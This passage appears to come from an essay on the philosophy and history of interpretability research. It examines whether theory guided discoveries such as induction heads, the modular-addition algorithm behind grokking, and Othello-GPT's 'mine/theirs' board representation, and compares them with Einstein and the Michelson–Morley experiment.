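Even if all of that is true, it doesn't settle whether a particular theory guided a particular search. In *The Nature and Context of Exploratory Experimentation*, the philosopher Waters (2007) distinguishes theory-driven experiments from theory-informed ones, and says that exploratory experiments are typically theory-informed. Exploratory researchers rely on plenty of theory, but they don't use a theory of the phenomenon to narrow their attention to a few possible findings. The bracket team's knowledge of what a head is informs its sweep in this way.

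Elliott's example is a 2005 plan for finding out which nanoparticles are poisonous. It told toxicologists to measure the particles' size, shape, surface charge, crystal structure, porosity and a good many other properties, because nobody knew which ones mattered. Every item on the list comes from existing chemistry or physics, so the plan is certainly theory-informed. But the length of the list shows how little the toxicologists could predict. (They did have one expectation from ordinary toxicology, that harm rises with the mass of the dose, and it proved unreliable. A smaller mass of finer particles can do as much damage or more, because it has more surface.)

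Even particle physics, a field full of theory, has such experiments. Karaca (2012), in *The Strong and Weak Senses of Theory-Ladenness of Experimentation*, includes the work at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center between 1967 and 1973, in which physicists scattered electrons off protons. They found a regularity called scaling, which was a decisive step towards the modern theory of the force between quarks. Building and reading the detectors still required a great deal of physics.

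Hanson's point also applies to every experiment, so it can't distinguish one from another. Without any theory, the bracket team would have had no experiment. The counterfactual test removes only the theory credited with the discovery and leaves the team everything else it knew.

Waters himself says that his distinction has several dimensions, some of them matters of degree, and that a largely exploratory research programme can include theory-driven experiments. Colaço objects to a related view, that exploratory experiments may draw on background theory but not on a theory of the system under study. Neuroscientists who stimulate parts of the brain with magnetic pulses often have a theory of the region they are stimulating. The theory is too coarse to predict what they want to know, so they use it to decide where to stimulate and what to measure. They aren't testing the theory, but they would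 have run different experiments without it. Colaço's objection seems right, and it means that a discovery made through exploratory research can still depend on a theory.

A reader also cannot always tell from the procedure whether theory guided a discovery. Beauchemin and Staley argue in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation* that whether an experiment is exploratory depends on its aims and context, not on any built-in feature. They compare searches at the Large Hadron Collider that target a specific hypothesis about new physics with searches that are open to a wider range of departures from known physics. A patching sweep can likewise test a specific hypothesis or be exploratory, depending on its aims and context.

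### Did Michelson's experiment lead Einstein to relativity?

The same test applies to a much-studied case from physics, in which the supposed guide is an experiment and the discovery is a theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along paths at right angles, and recombined them to form a pattern of bright and dark bands. If the earth was moving through the ether, turning the apparatus should have shifted the bands. They saw nothing like the expected shift. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, light has the same speed for all observers in uniform motion, so the bands should not move.

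Time's *The Origin of Relativity* reported that the historian Gerald Holton went through Einstein's papers at Princeton to check whether Einstein had developed relativity to explain Michelson's baffling experiment, as textbooks had said for more than half a century. According to the editors' notes to *Einstein's Lecture at Kyoto University*, Holton (1969), in *Einstein, Michelson, and the "Crucial" Experiment*, found that the documentary evidence for the experiment's crucial role was meagre and at best indirect.

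Einstein opened his 1905 paper on special relativity with a puzzle about a magnet and a coil of wire. Moving either one past the other produces the same current, but physicists of the day explained it differently depending on which one moved. He then mentioned unsuccessful attempts to detect the earth's motion relative to the "light medium", without naming Michelson or anyone else who had made them. He first cited the Michelson–Morley experiment in a 1907 review article. He discussed it many times after that, but mostly as evidence for the theory rather than as part of how he arrived at it.

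The case is hard because few documents survive from the years before 1905, and Einstein's later recollections don't agree. In 1950 he told the physicist Robert Shankland that other results had influenced him more, among them measurements of the speed of light in moving water. But in his 1922 Kyoto lecture, which Holton did not discuss, he apparently said that he had learned of Michelson's result as a student and that it had started him toward special relativity. The lecture survives through a Japanese physicist's account, and translators disagree about that passage.

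Even if Einstein knew of the experiment, the test is whether he would have taken a different route without it. He would still have had the magnet and the coil, and other failed attempts to detect the ether, so his route would probably have been much the same. An indirect influence is harder to rule out. Einstein had read the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, who had changed his theory to accommodate Michelson's result. Without the experiment, Einstein might have read a different version of that theory.

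The textbook story seems to have arisen because relativity explains the missing shift so well that people assumed Einstein developed it for that purpose. When a theory explains a finding well, interpretability researchers could make the reverse mistake of assuming that the theory led someone to the finding.

*Einstein's Discovery of Special Relativity*, a reply to Holton, accepts that the experiment had little influence on Einstein but rejects Holton's further claim that major discoveries are mainly a matter of private insights that nobody can spell out. Einstein may still have been guided by considerations that were not experimental but that any physicist could have discussed. His thinking about the magnet and coil seems to be an example. He thought that only relative motion should matter, so the accepted explanation looked wrong to him.

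### The five roles in a table

For an interpretability paper, the theory to take away is the one that the paper or its readers credit with the discovery.

| Role of the theory | In the bracket example | Without the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The team studies brackets because they require memory | It might have studied indentation |
| Supplying concepts and tools | The team thinks in terms of heads and patches them | It might have examined other parts, or described the same part differently |
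| Predicting a specific result | The team looks for a head that attends to the last open bracket | It would have had no reason to look for that pattern first |
| Making an existing result look wrong | An old result conflicts with the theory, so the team looks for a second head | It would have left the old result alone |
| Explaining a result afterwards | The team finds the head, then learns of the theory | The search would have been the same |

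## How were induction heads and the modular addition algorithm found?

Induction heads and the algorithm a small network uses for modular addition are standard examples of successful interpretability. In both cases, researchers can explain which parts of a transformer do what, and the people who did the work have described it more than once. Their accounts mostly agree about the results but give rather different impressions of where the work began and what it was for.

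### A head that continues repetitions

If a text mentions "James Bond" and "James" appears again a page later, an induction head will raise the model's score for "Bond" as the next token. Nanda gave this example when Filan interviewed him, but admitted that it isn't a very good use of the head, since a comma could just as easily have followed the first "James". Longer repetitions are more useful. If a forum post quotes thirty tokens from an earlier one, a model that recognises the first five can easily predict the other twenty-five.

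A model can copy a word from earlier in the text even if it never saw that word in training. Quanta Magazine (2022) used the example of "Gigamuru", an invented surname that a model can't have memorised anything about.

Two heads in different layers produce this behaviour:

1. At "Bond", a previous token head copies "James" from the token before into Bond's running list of numbers.
2. At the second "James", the induction head forms a query for tokens that follow "James". Its key at "Bond" comes from what the first head wrote there, so the two match and the head attends to "Bond".
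3. The induction head copies "Bond" to the current position, which raises the score for "Bond" as the next token.

An attention head scores a pair of tokens using only what the model has stored at those two positions. Nothing stored at "Bond" shows which token came before it until a head in an earlier layer writes that information there, so a model with a single layer of attention can't build this circuit. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the name "induction head" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They use the term "K-composition" for cases where one head's output feeds another head's keys.

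The circuit doesn't explain everything these heads do. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported a test of it in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Redwood replaced the heads' attention in a two-layer model with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's contribution remained. A perfect previous token head preserved 99% of it. An induction head that followed the simple rule preserved about 65%, and letting it also match the last two tokens added another 10%.

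### Did the mathematics lead to the heads?

The 2021 paper came from the AI company Anthropic, where Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, led the project. Most of it concerns a way of rewriting transformers so that people can read them. If x stands for the running lists of all the tokens, a head's attention pattern is

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

and its output is (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x, where each W is a matrix of learned weights. The symbol ⊗ means that A mixes information between tokens while W_O W_V acts on each token's list separately. The product W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head attends and W_O W_V determines what it moves from there, so one can study the two separately.

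Because layers only add to the running lists, one can multiply out a model with only attention layers into a sum of separate paths from input to output. In a one-layer model, each head's path amounts to a table of patterns such as "keep … in mind". These tables explain some of the model's mistakes. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because what it copies depends only on "keep".

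With two layers, one head can feed another. Elhage and colleagues measure how strongly an earlier head feeds a later head's keys with the score

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_QK is the later head's W_Qᵀ W_K, W_OV is the earlier head's W_O W_V, and the bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. They subtracted the score that random matrices would get. In the model they analysed, one first-layer head fed the keys of a few second-layer heads, and the layers seemed to have little other connection.

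They then looked at what those second-layer heads attended to in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, and found that it was often an earlier copy of the token about to come next. They tested the resulting hypothesis on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is no help. The heads still followed the repetition. Finally, they checked the weights. A head that matches and copies tokens should have matrices that tend to map a token to itself, which usually gives them positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads had strongly positive ones.

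Read in order, the paper suggests that theory guided the discovery. The framework provides a score, the researchers use it to pick out some heads, and those heads turn out to do something interesting. Elhage and colleagues encourage this reading when they ask whether their last check was circular, since they "originally looked at these attention heads" because the heads had high K-composition.

But the score had a bug. Olah explained in a later correction that the team's software had computed a different quantity, roughly how much a later head builds its queries from the part of the running list where an earlier head wrote. An induction head does this with a previous token head, so the faulty plot made the induction heads stand out and filtered out other connections. The corrected plot shows more of those connections, including two induction heads that also draw on a head attending to the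 last several tokens. If the original plot led anybody to the heads, some of its clarity came from the bug.

Induction heads probably weren't first found through the plot, though. The contribution statement credits Olah with discovering them, and Olah and Nanda together with analyzing the small models. That analysis drew heavily on earlier experiments, many of them by Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson. Nanda told Filan that he joined Anthropic after the discovery, so at least his share of the analysis came later, and "originally" may refer only to the start of that analysis.

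The contribution statement doesn't explain how Olah noticed the heads. When Filan asked why the team had found induction before anything else, Nanda guessed that induction is so useful that models devote a lot of resources to it, and that it is easy to see. If a passage repeats after 100 tokens, each token in the second copy attends 99 tokens back, which produces a diagonal stripe in a plot of the attention pattern. Elhage and Olsson had built an internal website where colleagues could enter text and view such patterns. The paper doesn't show the website, but the authors call it very important to the evolution of their thinking. Quanta Magazine's account is simpler: the team moved from one layer to two and "a solution emerged".

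If Olah saw a stripe while browsing, he didn't need the framework to find the heads, but he would still have needed something like it to explain them, because the stripe doesn't show that the head depends on another one in the layer below. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" lists the discovery of induction heads among the contributions to the framework itself, which it says grew out of a year of conversations and experiments. Like Ampère's concept of current, some of the theory at the front of the paper may have come from the findings that follow it.

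### A bump and six arguments

In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues made a much bigger claim, that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning here means that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start. They measured it by comparing the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts, at the 50th and the 500th token. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), and presented six arguments:

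1. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improves abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on their measure. Induction heads form in the same short period.
2. If researchers alter the architecture so that one layer is enough to make an induction head, one-layer models improve in the same way.
3. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
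4. Some induction heads in large models also match more abstract patterns. One of them attends from words in one language to the corresponding place in a translation.
5. In small models, the weights show how induction heads work, and the same mechanism could naturally extend to abstract patterns.
6. Large models look like small ones on all these measurements, so what is true of small models is probably true of large ones.

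"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades each of its arguments and calls the whole case circumstantial. Its best evidence comes from removing heads, but this was not done in the largest models, where the claim that induction heads account for "most" in-context learning depends mainly on correlation. Nanda, a co-author, told Filan that the sixth argument was "kind of cheating".

According to the contribution statement, Olah first discovered what the team calls the "induction bump" in a two-layer model. It is a visible bump in the training loss curve, which is normally smooth. Olah had the idea of checking which of the model's predictions changed most over the bump, and he made the connection to in-context learning.

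The paper's first argument includes a comparison of this kind. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, most of the changes over the bump involve repeated tokens. The model gets much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both earlier times. Olsson and colleagues present this as anecdotal support for the induction head hypothesis, but looking at individual predictions seems to have been part of how Olah arrived at the hypothesis in the first place.

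Olsson then did most of the research, including "many iterations of experiments" that the final paper leaves out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested presenting the case as a set of arguments, and he, Olah, Olsson and Elhage refined them in conversation. They also seem to have reordered the arguments. The abstract heads appear in the fourth argument of the published version, but the fifth refers to the ones "we saw in Argument 2", and the contribution statement mentions the heads showcased in "Claim 2". The most likely explanation is that the authors moved the section and missed two references to its old position.

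By December 2021, Elhage and colleagues had already written that induction heads appeared to be a central driver of in-context learning in models of all sizes. In a comment on *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post announcing the 2021 paper, one author mentioned working on a second paper about the induction bump, which the team had already described in a series of videos. So the team knew about both the heads and the bump before it published either paper. Neither contribution statement establishes whether Olah saw the heads or the bump first.

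The 2022 paper is not deceptive, since its introduction explains that most of the evidence came from discovering and studying the abrupt change in training. But a reader who takes the six arguments as a research plan will misunderstand how the research was done.

Filan asked Nanda about this way of writing, noting that papers with several lines of evidence rarely include one that counted against the claim. He wondered whether the number of lines should impress a reader. Nanda answered, consistent with his later advice on research, that researchers do the confirmatory work after they have convinced themselves with evidence that is "a bit janky and a bit weird". Each argument was a polished investigation of its own, and the team had to rerun experiments more than once after finding major bugs. He advised readers to check whether the arguments share assumptions instead of counting how many there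 are.

By that standard the second argument adds the most, and it is also where theory most clearly guided the research. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token. Elhage trained models in which each head could blend the key at position j with the one before it:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns the proportion s during training. With this change, a head no longer depends on an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, one-layer models should now show it and deeper models may show it sooner. Both happened. Someone who had seen only the bump, or only the stripe, would have had no reason to try blending keys. Here a theory predicted a specific result, although the discoveries that made the paper possible came earlier.

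Scaling laws are smooth rules that relate a model's size to its loss. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues think the lack of induction heads is a plausible reason. Kaplan's result was available to follow up, but they don't report that it led them to the heads.

More recent work has weakened the claim about large models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which encode the task that a set of examples illustrates, by removing each kind from 12 language models. The models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models, though many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Olsson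 and colleagues used a slightly different measure, improvement over the length of a text rather than success on example tasks. Still, extrapolating from small models now looks riskier than it did in 2022.

### How a network adds on a circle

The second discovery began with a puzzle about training that researchers at OpenAI found and called grokking. A small network trained on part of an arithmetic table may first memorise those examples and fail on all the others, then suddenly start getting the others right if training continues for long enough.

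According to a popular story, OpenAI researchers discovered grokking because someone left a training run going over a holiday. MIT Technology Review reported in 2024 that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards had accidentally left experiments running for days instead of hours, and were surprised by the results. This supports the claim that the discovery was accidental, but the holiday is harder to confirm. That detail may come partly from Nanda, who was on holiday when he started working on the problem.

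Nanda studied modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 with a modulus of 12. He used a modulus of 113, which gives 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them for 40,000 passes through the data. He trained it with weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero. The network memorised its examples within about 1,000 passes, but its performance on the other pairs didn't improve sharply until after about 9,000.

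The algorithm it ended up with uses trigonometry. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. Going past 113 takes it round to the start again, which handles the wrapping automatically. For inputs a and b and a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number:

1. The first layer looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The network only has to memorise these for 113 values.
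2. The middle of the network multiplies them together in pairs.
3. It combines the products into the cosine and sine of the sum. For example, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
4. For each possible answer c, it computes a score that is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer always gets the highest score. With a single frequency, that score may be only slightly higher than the others. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies.

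The example is 100 + 20, which equals 7 modulo 113. The table uses three frequencies, k = 1, 20 and 40, chosen for illustration.

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.443 | −0.608 | 0.833 |
| 13 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 0.712 | 2.582 |

With only the first frequency, 7 scores less than 0.002 higher than 8. With all three frequencies, 7 scores more than 0.4 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers, 13 and its mirror image 1.

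The evidence that the network does this is unusually good. The first layer strongly represents only a handful of the sine and cosine waves that it could. The neurons fall into clusters, most of which deal with a single frequency. A sum of five cosines of the form above accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output, and the predictions improved when Nanda replaced the output with that sum.

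### What was the project about?

Nanda first described this work in a blog post in August 2022. He stressed that he hadn't predicted the algorithm or done anything to encourage it, and that he discovered it only by reverse engineering the weights. He also mentioned that Tom Lieberum, who contributed to the early stages, had observed that the network's activations and weights were strongly periodic, rising and falling in regular waves. Fourier analysis, the standard mathematics for breaking such patterns into sines and cosines, was then an obvious tool to try.

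In the same post, Nanda wrote that he really did the project because he was on holiday and got "nerd-sniped", meaning that he couldn't resist the puzzle. He made this remark while discussing why the work matters for AI safety, and admitted that he thought of those reasons afterwards. The remark explains why he took up the project, not how he found the algorithm, which took weeks of deliberate work.

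The post's main claim was about grokking, not the algorithm. Nanda had left Anthropic by then, and he wrote that the induction bump had inspired a lot of his analysis. He noticed that when he trained the network on nearly all the pairs, it didn't grok but still improved abruptly, much as language models do when induction heads form. This led him to hypothesize that if a network learns a task abruptly when it has plenty of data, it will grok the task when it has less data and enough weight decay.

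He found this in three other tasks, including one he had designed to require induction heads. The test was fairly forgiving, because he adjusted the amount of data by hand until he found an amount at which grokking occurred, which was 700 examples for five-digit addition. But the theory from one discovery did affect what he tried in the next.

Nanda, Lawrence Chan, Lieberum, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt published the work in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. This version opens with the more general problem that networks sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, so it would be useful to have measures that reveal gradual progress beforehand. Nanda and his co-authors argue that interpretability can provide such measures, and they use modular addition as their case study.

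"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" uses two measures to track how the modular addition algorithm develops during training. "Restricted loss" keeps only the waves that the algorithm needs and measures how well the network does on unseen pairs of numbers. "Excluded loss" removes those waves and measures how much worse the network does on the training examples. Both show the network coming to depend on the algorithm well before its ordinary test performance improves. Test performance jumps when the network loses what it had memorised, which until then had outweighed the algorithm's correct answers.

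Nanda told Filan that he reverse engineered the modular addition algorithm and then devised the progress measures. He could hardly have devised the measures first, since both require knowing which waves to keep or delete. The paper doesn't conceal this dependence, but its argument starts with the measures, so someone who read only the opening might suppose that the team set out to find progress measures and chose modular addition to try them on.

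Filan interviewed Nanda while the paper was under review. Nanda said that preparing the submission had meant thinking "hard about crafting a narrative". He agreed with Filan that a progress measure is of limited use if nobody knows what level of it signals an imminent jump, and added that having to understand the finished network first was another major weakness.

In the same interview, Nanda said that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he figured out what the network was doing, then spent another week or two refining the answer. By then the algorithm seemed to him an obvious way for a network to do modular addition, and Filan agreed that it made a lot of sense once you saw it, but Nanda insisted that it had not been obvious beforehand. He knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with it independently, so a theorist might have predicted it, but Nanda found it by studying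 the weights.

Some months after the ICLR paper came out, Nanda wrote a review of his post on the work and again described its purpose differently. He now thought its main value was proving that people could reverse engineer a non-trivial algorithm from a trained network at all, and that he had picked an ideal problem for this "semi-accidentally". He also recalled that peer review had made the paper clearer but pushed some of his more interesting speculation into an appendix.

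All these accounts agree that someone worked the algorithm out from the weights, though they all come from Nanda or a team he led. They give different purposes for the project: first to explain grokking, then to find a way to track sudden abilities, then to demonstrate that interpretability is possible. In this case, the published narrative is least reliable about why the researchers did the work.

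Theory still contributed a good deal to this discovery. Nanda used the transformer circuits framework to work out which matrices to multiply together and to separate the network's parts, and he used Fourier analysis to make sense of the weights. Without them, he might have seen waves in his plots but not found the algorithm. The more specific theory came later, when the algorithm turned out to be closely linked to representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes symmetries using matrices. Representation theory explained the original result, and when Nanda spoke to Filan, he was mentoring a project that had used it to extend the algorithm to other operations.

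### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks do not always add the way Nanda's algorithm does, though it had seemed obvious that they would. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained networks on modular addition with small changes to the design. Some learned Nanda's algorithm, which Zhong's team calls the Clock. Others learned a different algorithm, the Pizza, and some used several algorithms side by side.

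A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle. But instead of multiplying waves to add the angles, it averages the positions of the two points, which gives the point halfway between them. The line from the centre of the circle through this midpoint identifies the sum. The score for an answer c is roughly

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the same as before. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are. It falls towards zero when they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and hardly indicates any direction. Other frequencies have to compensate. This dependence on a − b distinguishes the two algorithms.

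Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in networks with ordinary attention, so their result doesn't overturn Nanda's account of the network he studied, but it does limit how far that account can be generalised. In 2022 Nanda had reported that a simpler network without attention learned the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues got the Pizza by making attention uniform, so that claim is worth rechecking. Both algorithms arrange the numbers in circles and use only a few frequencies. Nanda started with no algorithm in mind and had to work one out from the weights, but a later researcher who already knew the Clock could see the same circles in a Pizza network and stop investigating too soon.

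## Did the linear representation hypothesis lead to the Othello result?

Nanda found the modular addition algorithm in a network's weights without a theory that predicted it. His work on a network that learned the board game Othello looks like the opposite case, because he and his co-authors present the result as a success for the linear representation hypothesis, the theory that networks represent features as directions. Nanda also turned his research notes into an account of the project, so readers can check at each step whether the theory made a difference.

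### A network that tracks a board it never sees

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc may change colour many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", with no rules or description of the board. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check whether it had just memorised games, they trained a second copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four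 possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two people call out their Othello moves, and starts calling out legal moves itself. Somebody then finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current board.

To look for a representation of the board, Li and his co-authors trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They began with linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations. The best of these got 20.4% of squares wrong. This is poor because about half the squares are occupied on average, so a probe that classified empty squares correctly but picked disc colours at random would get roughly a quarter wrong. Linear probes on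 an untrained network also got about a quarter wrong.

Li and colleagues then tried non-linear probes, which were small two-layer networks. The error rate fell to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. They concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

The non-linear probes might have computed part of the board state themselves, but Li's team also had evidence that the network used what the probes found. They gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square, and repeated this at each later layer. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

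It now looks well established that language models trained on Othello form some representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout. But in 2022 the form of the representation was a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, because nobody could find a direction for a feature that the network apparently computed and used.

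### Mine and theirs

In March 2023, Nanda reported in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the model does represent the board state with linear directions. Li's team had missed them because they looked for the wrong feature. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as belonging either to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

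In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later compared the two descriptions systematically. Linear probes were right about 75% of the time for black, white and empty, and 99.6% of the time for mine, yours and empty. The best non-linear probe for colours was slightly less accurate than the latter, at 98.7%.

Two short games show why the first kind of linear probe fails. In the first, black opens at E3, which turns the white disc on E4 black, and white replies at D3. In the second, black opens at C5, white replies at C4, and the disc on E4 stays white throughout. Suppose the network stores the disc on E4 as +1 when it is "mine" and −1 when it is "theirs".

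| Disc on E4 | After move 1 (white to play) | After move 2 (black to play) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (E3, D3) | theirs: −1 | mine: +1 |
| White (C5, C4) | mine: +1 | theirs: −1 |

The disc doesn't change colour between the two moves in either game, but the stored number changes sign. A linear probe for black multiplies that number by a weight w, adds a constant b, and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. Classifying the disc correctly at both moves of the first game requires −w + b > 0 and w + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The second game requires w + b < 0 and −w + b < 0, and adding these gives b < 0, so no choice of w and b works for both games.

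Giving the probe a second number for whose turn it is doesn't help, because that number cancels in the same way. A non-linear probe can combine the two numbers, since a disc is black if it is mine and black is to play, or theirs and white is to play. Nanda suspects that Li's non-linear probes learned to do this. A linear probe trained only on positions with black to play also works, because it deals with only one column of the table.

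### Twenty hours

Nanda did the core work in about 20 hours over two and a half days, as an experiment in doing research quickly. He published it as three posts, and the last describes the process.

He began without a clear plan. His main idea was to work out what one of Li's non-linear probes was computing, but this looked like a lot of trouble. Instead, he measured how much each layer contributed to the scores for different moves, then plotted attention patterns to look for interesting heads. He made little progress with the heads. A few attended only to every other move, but he didn't recognise this as his first hint until later.

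He then turned to activation patching. He wanted two games with similar boards that differed in some important way, but changing an early move tends to change everything after it. So he took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last one. This made one square, C0 (he numbered the squares from zero), illegal for the next move. He could then copy activations between the two runs to see which activations restored the network's score for C0.

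A few layers mattered much more than the others. He got sidetracked for a while looking at neurons in general, then went back to patching and tried individual ones. When he damaged the clean run by copying in neurons from the changed game, no single neuron was necessary. When he did the reverse and repaired the changed run, one neuron, L5N1393 (number 1393 in layer 5), recovered 75% of the effect by itself. If he had tried only the first kind of patching, he would have had much less reason to single it out.

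He gave up his broader search to study this neuron. He had already run the network on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, so he took the 30 positions where the neuron was most active and averaged their boards. Averaging the ordinary colours gave an unclear picture. When he reversed the colours on every other move, the average very clearly showed an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the player's own on E2. He doesn't remember exactly how he thought of reversing them.

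C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal. If C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, then a disc on C0 traps the one on D1. The neuron detected one of the ways C0 can be a legal move, and it did so for both players.

Some other neurons also made sense only on the flipped board. Nanda had just decided to investigate another neuron in depth when he wrote in his notes that linear probes might have done badly because the game is turn-based. The network might not represent black and white at all, in which case training one probe across both players' turns would create a problem that only a non-linear probe could fix.

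His instinct was to look at many more neurons first. But he was late for work, and the idea would be important if true, so he went straight to training a linear probe. He had never trained a probe before and guessed the settings. He picked layer 6 because it seemed late enough to be safe, and trained separate probes for odd and even moves because this was easier to code than flipping the labels. The training curves soon showed that the probes worked.

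He also tried changing the board represented in the network's activations by reversing the sign of one square's coordinate along the new direction. The first attempt worked, though later ones needed some adjustment. He had only case studies at this point, which he called the weakest part of the investigation.

Even the names "mine" and "theirs" came later. Nanda had thought of the colours as the next player's and the previous player's, and credits Olah with the cleaner description.

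### How the publications present it

Nanda wrote in the opening summary of his first post that finding a linear representation underneath an apparently non-linear one "shows the real predictive power of this hypothesis". Further down, he explained that he had started with patching, noticed neurons that fired on alternate moves, and "stumbled upon" neuron 1393. A reader who stops at the summary will read about a successful prediction but miss his short account of how he found the answer.

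The paper came out that September. Nanda wrote it with Andrew Lee of the University of Michigan and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, who had also been an author of the original Othello paper. They introduce the linear representation hypothesis in the first paragraph and again say that it has "real predictive power". They describe Li's result as a case where linear probes had failed, and then present the solution:

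> Our key insight is that rather than encoding the *colours* of the board

the network encodes the board relative to the current player. They don't explain where the insight came from. The account of patching one changed move is gone, and so is neuron 1393.

Nanda and colleagues hint that the discovery was not entirely straightforward. They warn that researchers who use probes can project their own preconceptions onto a network, and add in a footnote that the mine-and-yours description is perfectly sensible "in hindsight". Someone who read only the paper could still reasonably imagine that the team trusted the hypothesis, asked which description of the board would make it true, and realised that Othello looks the same from both sides.

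According to the contribution statement, Nanda discovered the linear representation and led an initial version of the experiments, but Lee performed all the experiments in the paper. So Nanda had already made the discovery when Lee ran the published tests. Those tests are better evidence than Nanda's, which were a few case studies. Lee edited the board in 1,000 test positions by adding the new directions to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older, more complicated method.

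Nanda had seen heads that attend to alternate moves before he had the key insight, but he needed that insight to understand them. The paper presents these heads several pages after the insight, as a further sign that the network represents the board in terms of mine and yours.

Nanda and his co-authors thank Olah in their acknowledgements for drawing their attention to what the results implied for the linear representation hypothesis. This is odd if the hypothesis had been the point of the project from the beginning. Nanda may have held it as a general belief about networks without thinking of his project as a test of it, or the thanks may mainly concern how to present the finding. Either way, the hypothesis seems to have gained some of its prominence in the paper after the result.

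Nanda also put the theory first when he told the story that year in an interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. He said that linear probes had failed, which was weird because researchers normally think networks represent things as directions. He then found that the directions were for "mine" and "theirs". He left out the patching and the neuron. Earlier in the interview, he said that his biggest insights seemed to come from undirected exploration. Two years later, in *How I Think About My Research Process*, he used his account of the Othello project as an example of the exploration stage, not the later stage of testing hypotheses.

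### Olah's prediction

Nanda learned afterwards that Olah and Wattenberg had disagreed about the original result. In his first post, he says he gathers that Olah had pre-registered a prediction that the non-linear probe was doing computation on top of an underlying linear representation. Wattenberg thought the representation was genuinely non-linear.

This is second-hand, and Nanda gives neither the date nor the wording. If it is accurate, though, it is better support for the claim about predictive power than Nanda's own project is. Nanda says that he too had expected simpler linear features underneath, but he wrote this after finding them. He also says that Li's interventions had seemed to him like moderate evidence for the other side. Olah apparently committed himself in advance, against someone who knew the experiment from the inside and expected the opposite. (Other researchers in the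 field have recorded predictions before seeing their results, and not all did as well.)

Still, it was one prediction with two likely outcomes. A more serious difficulty is that the hypothesis doesn't specify which features a network will represent. If linear probes fail for black and white, that may only mean that nobody has found the right description yet, so a believer can keep trying others and count any success as confirmation.

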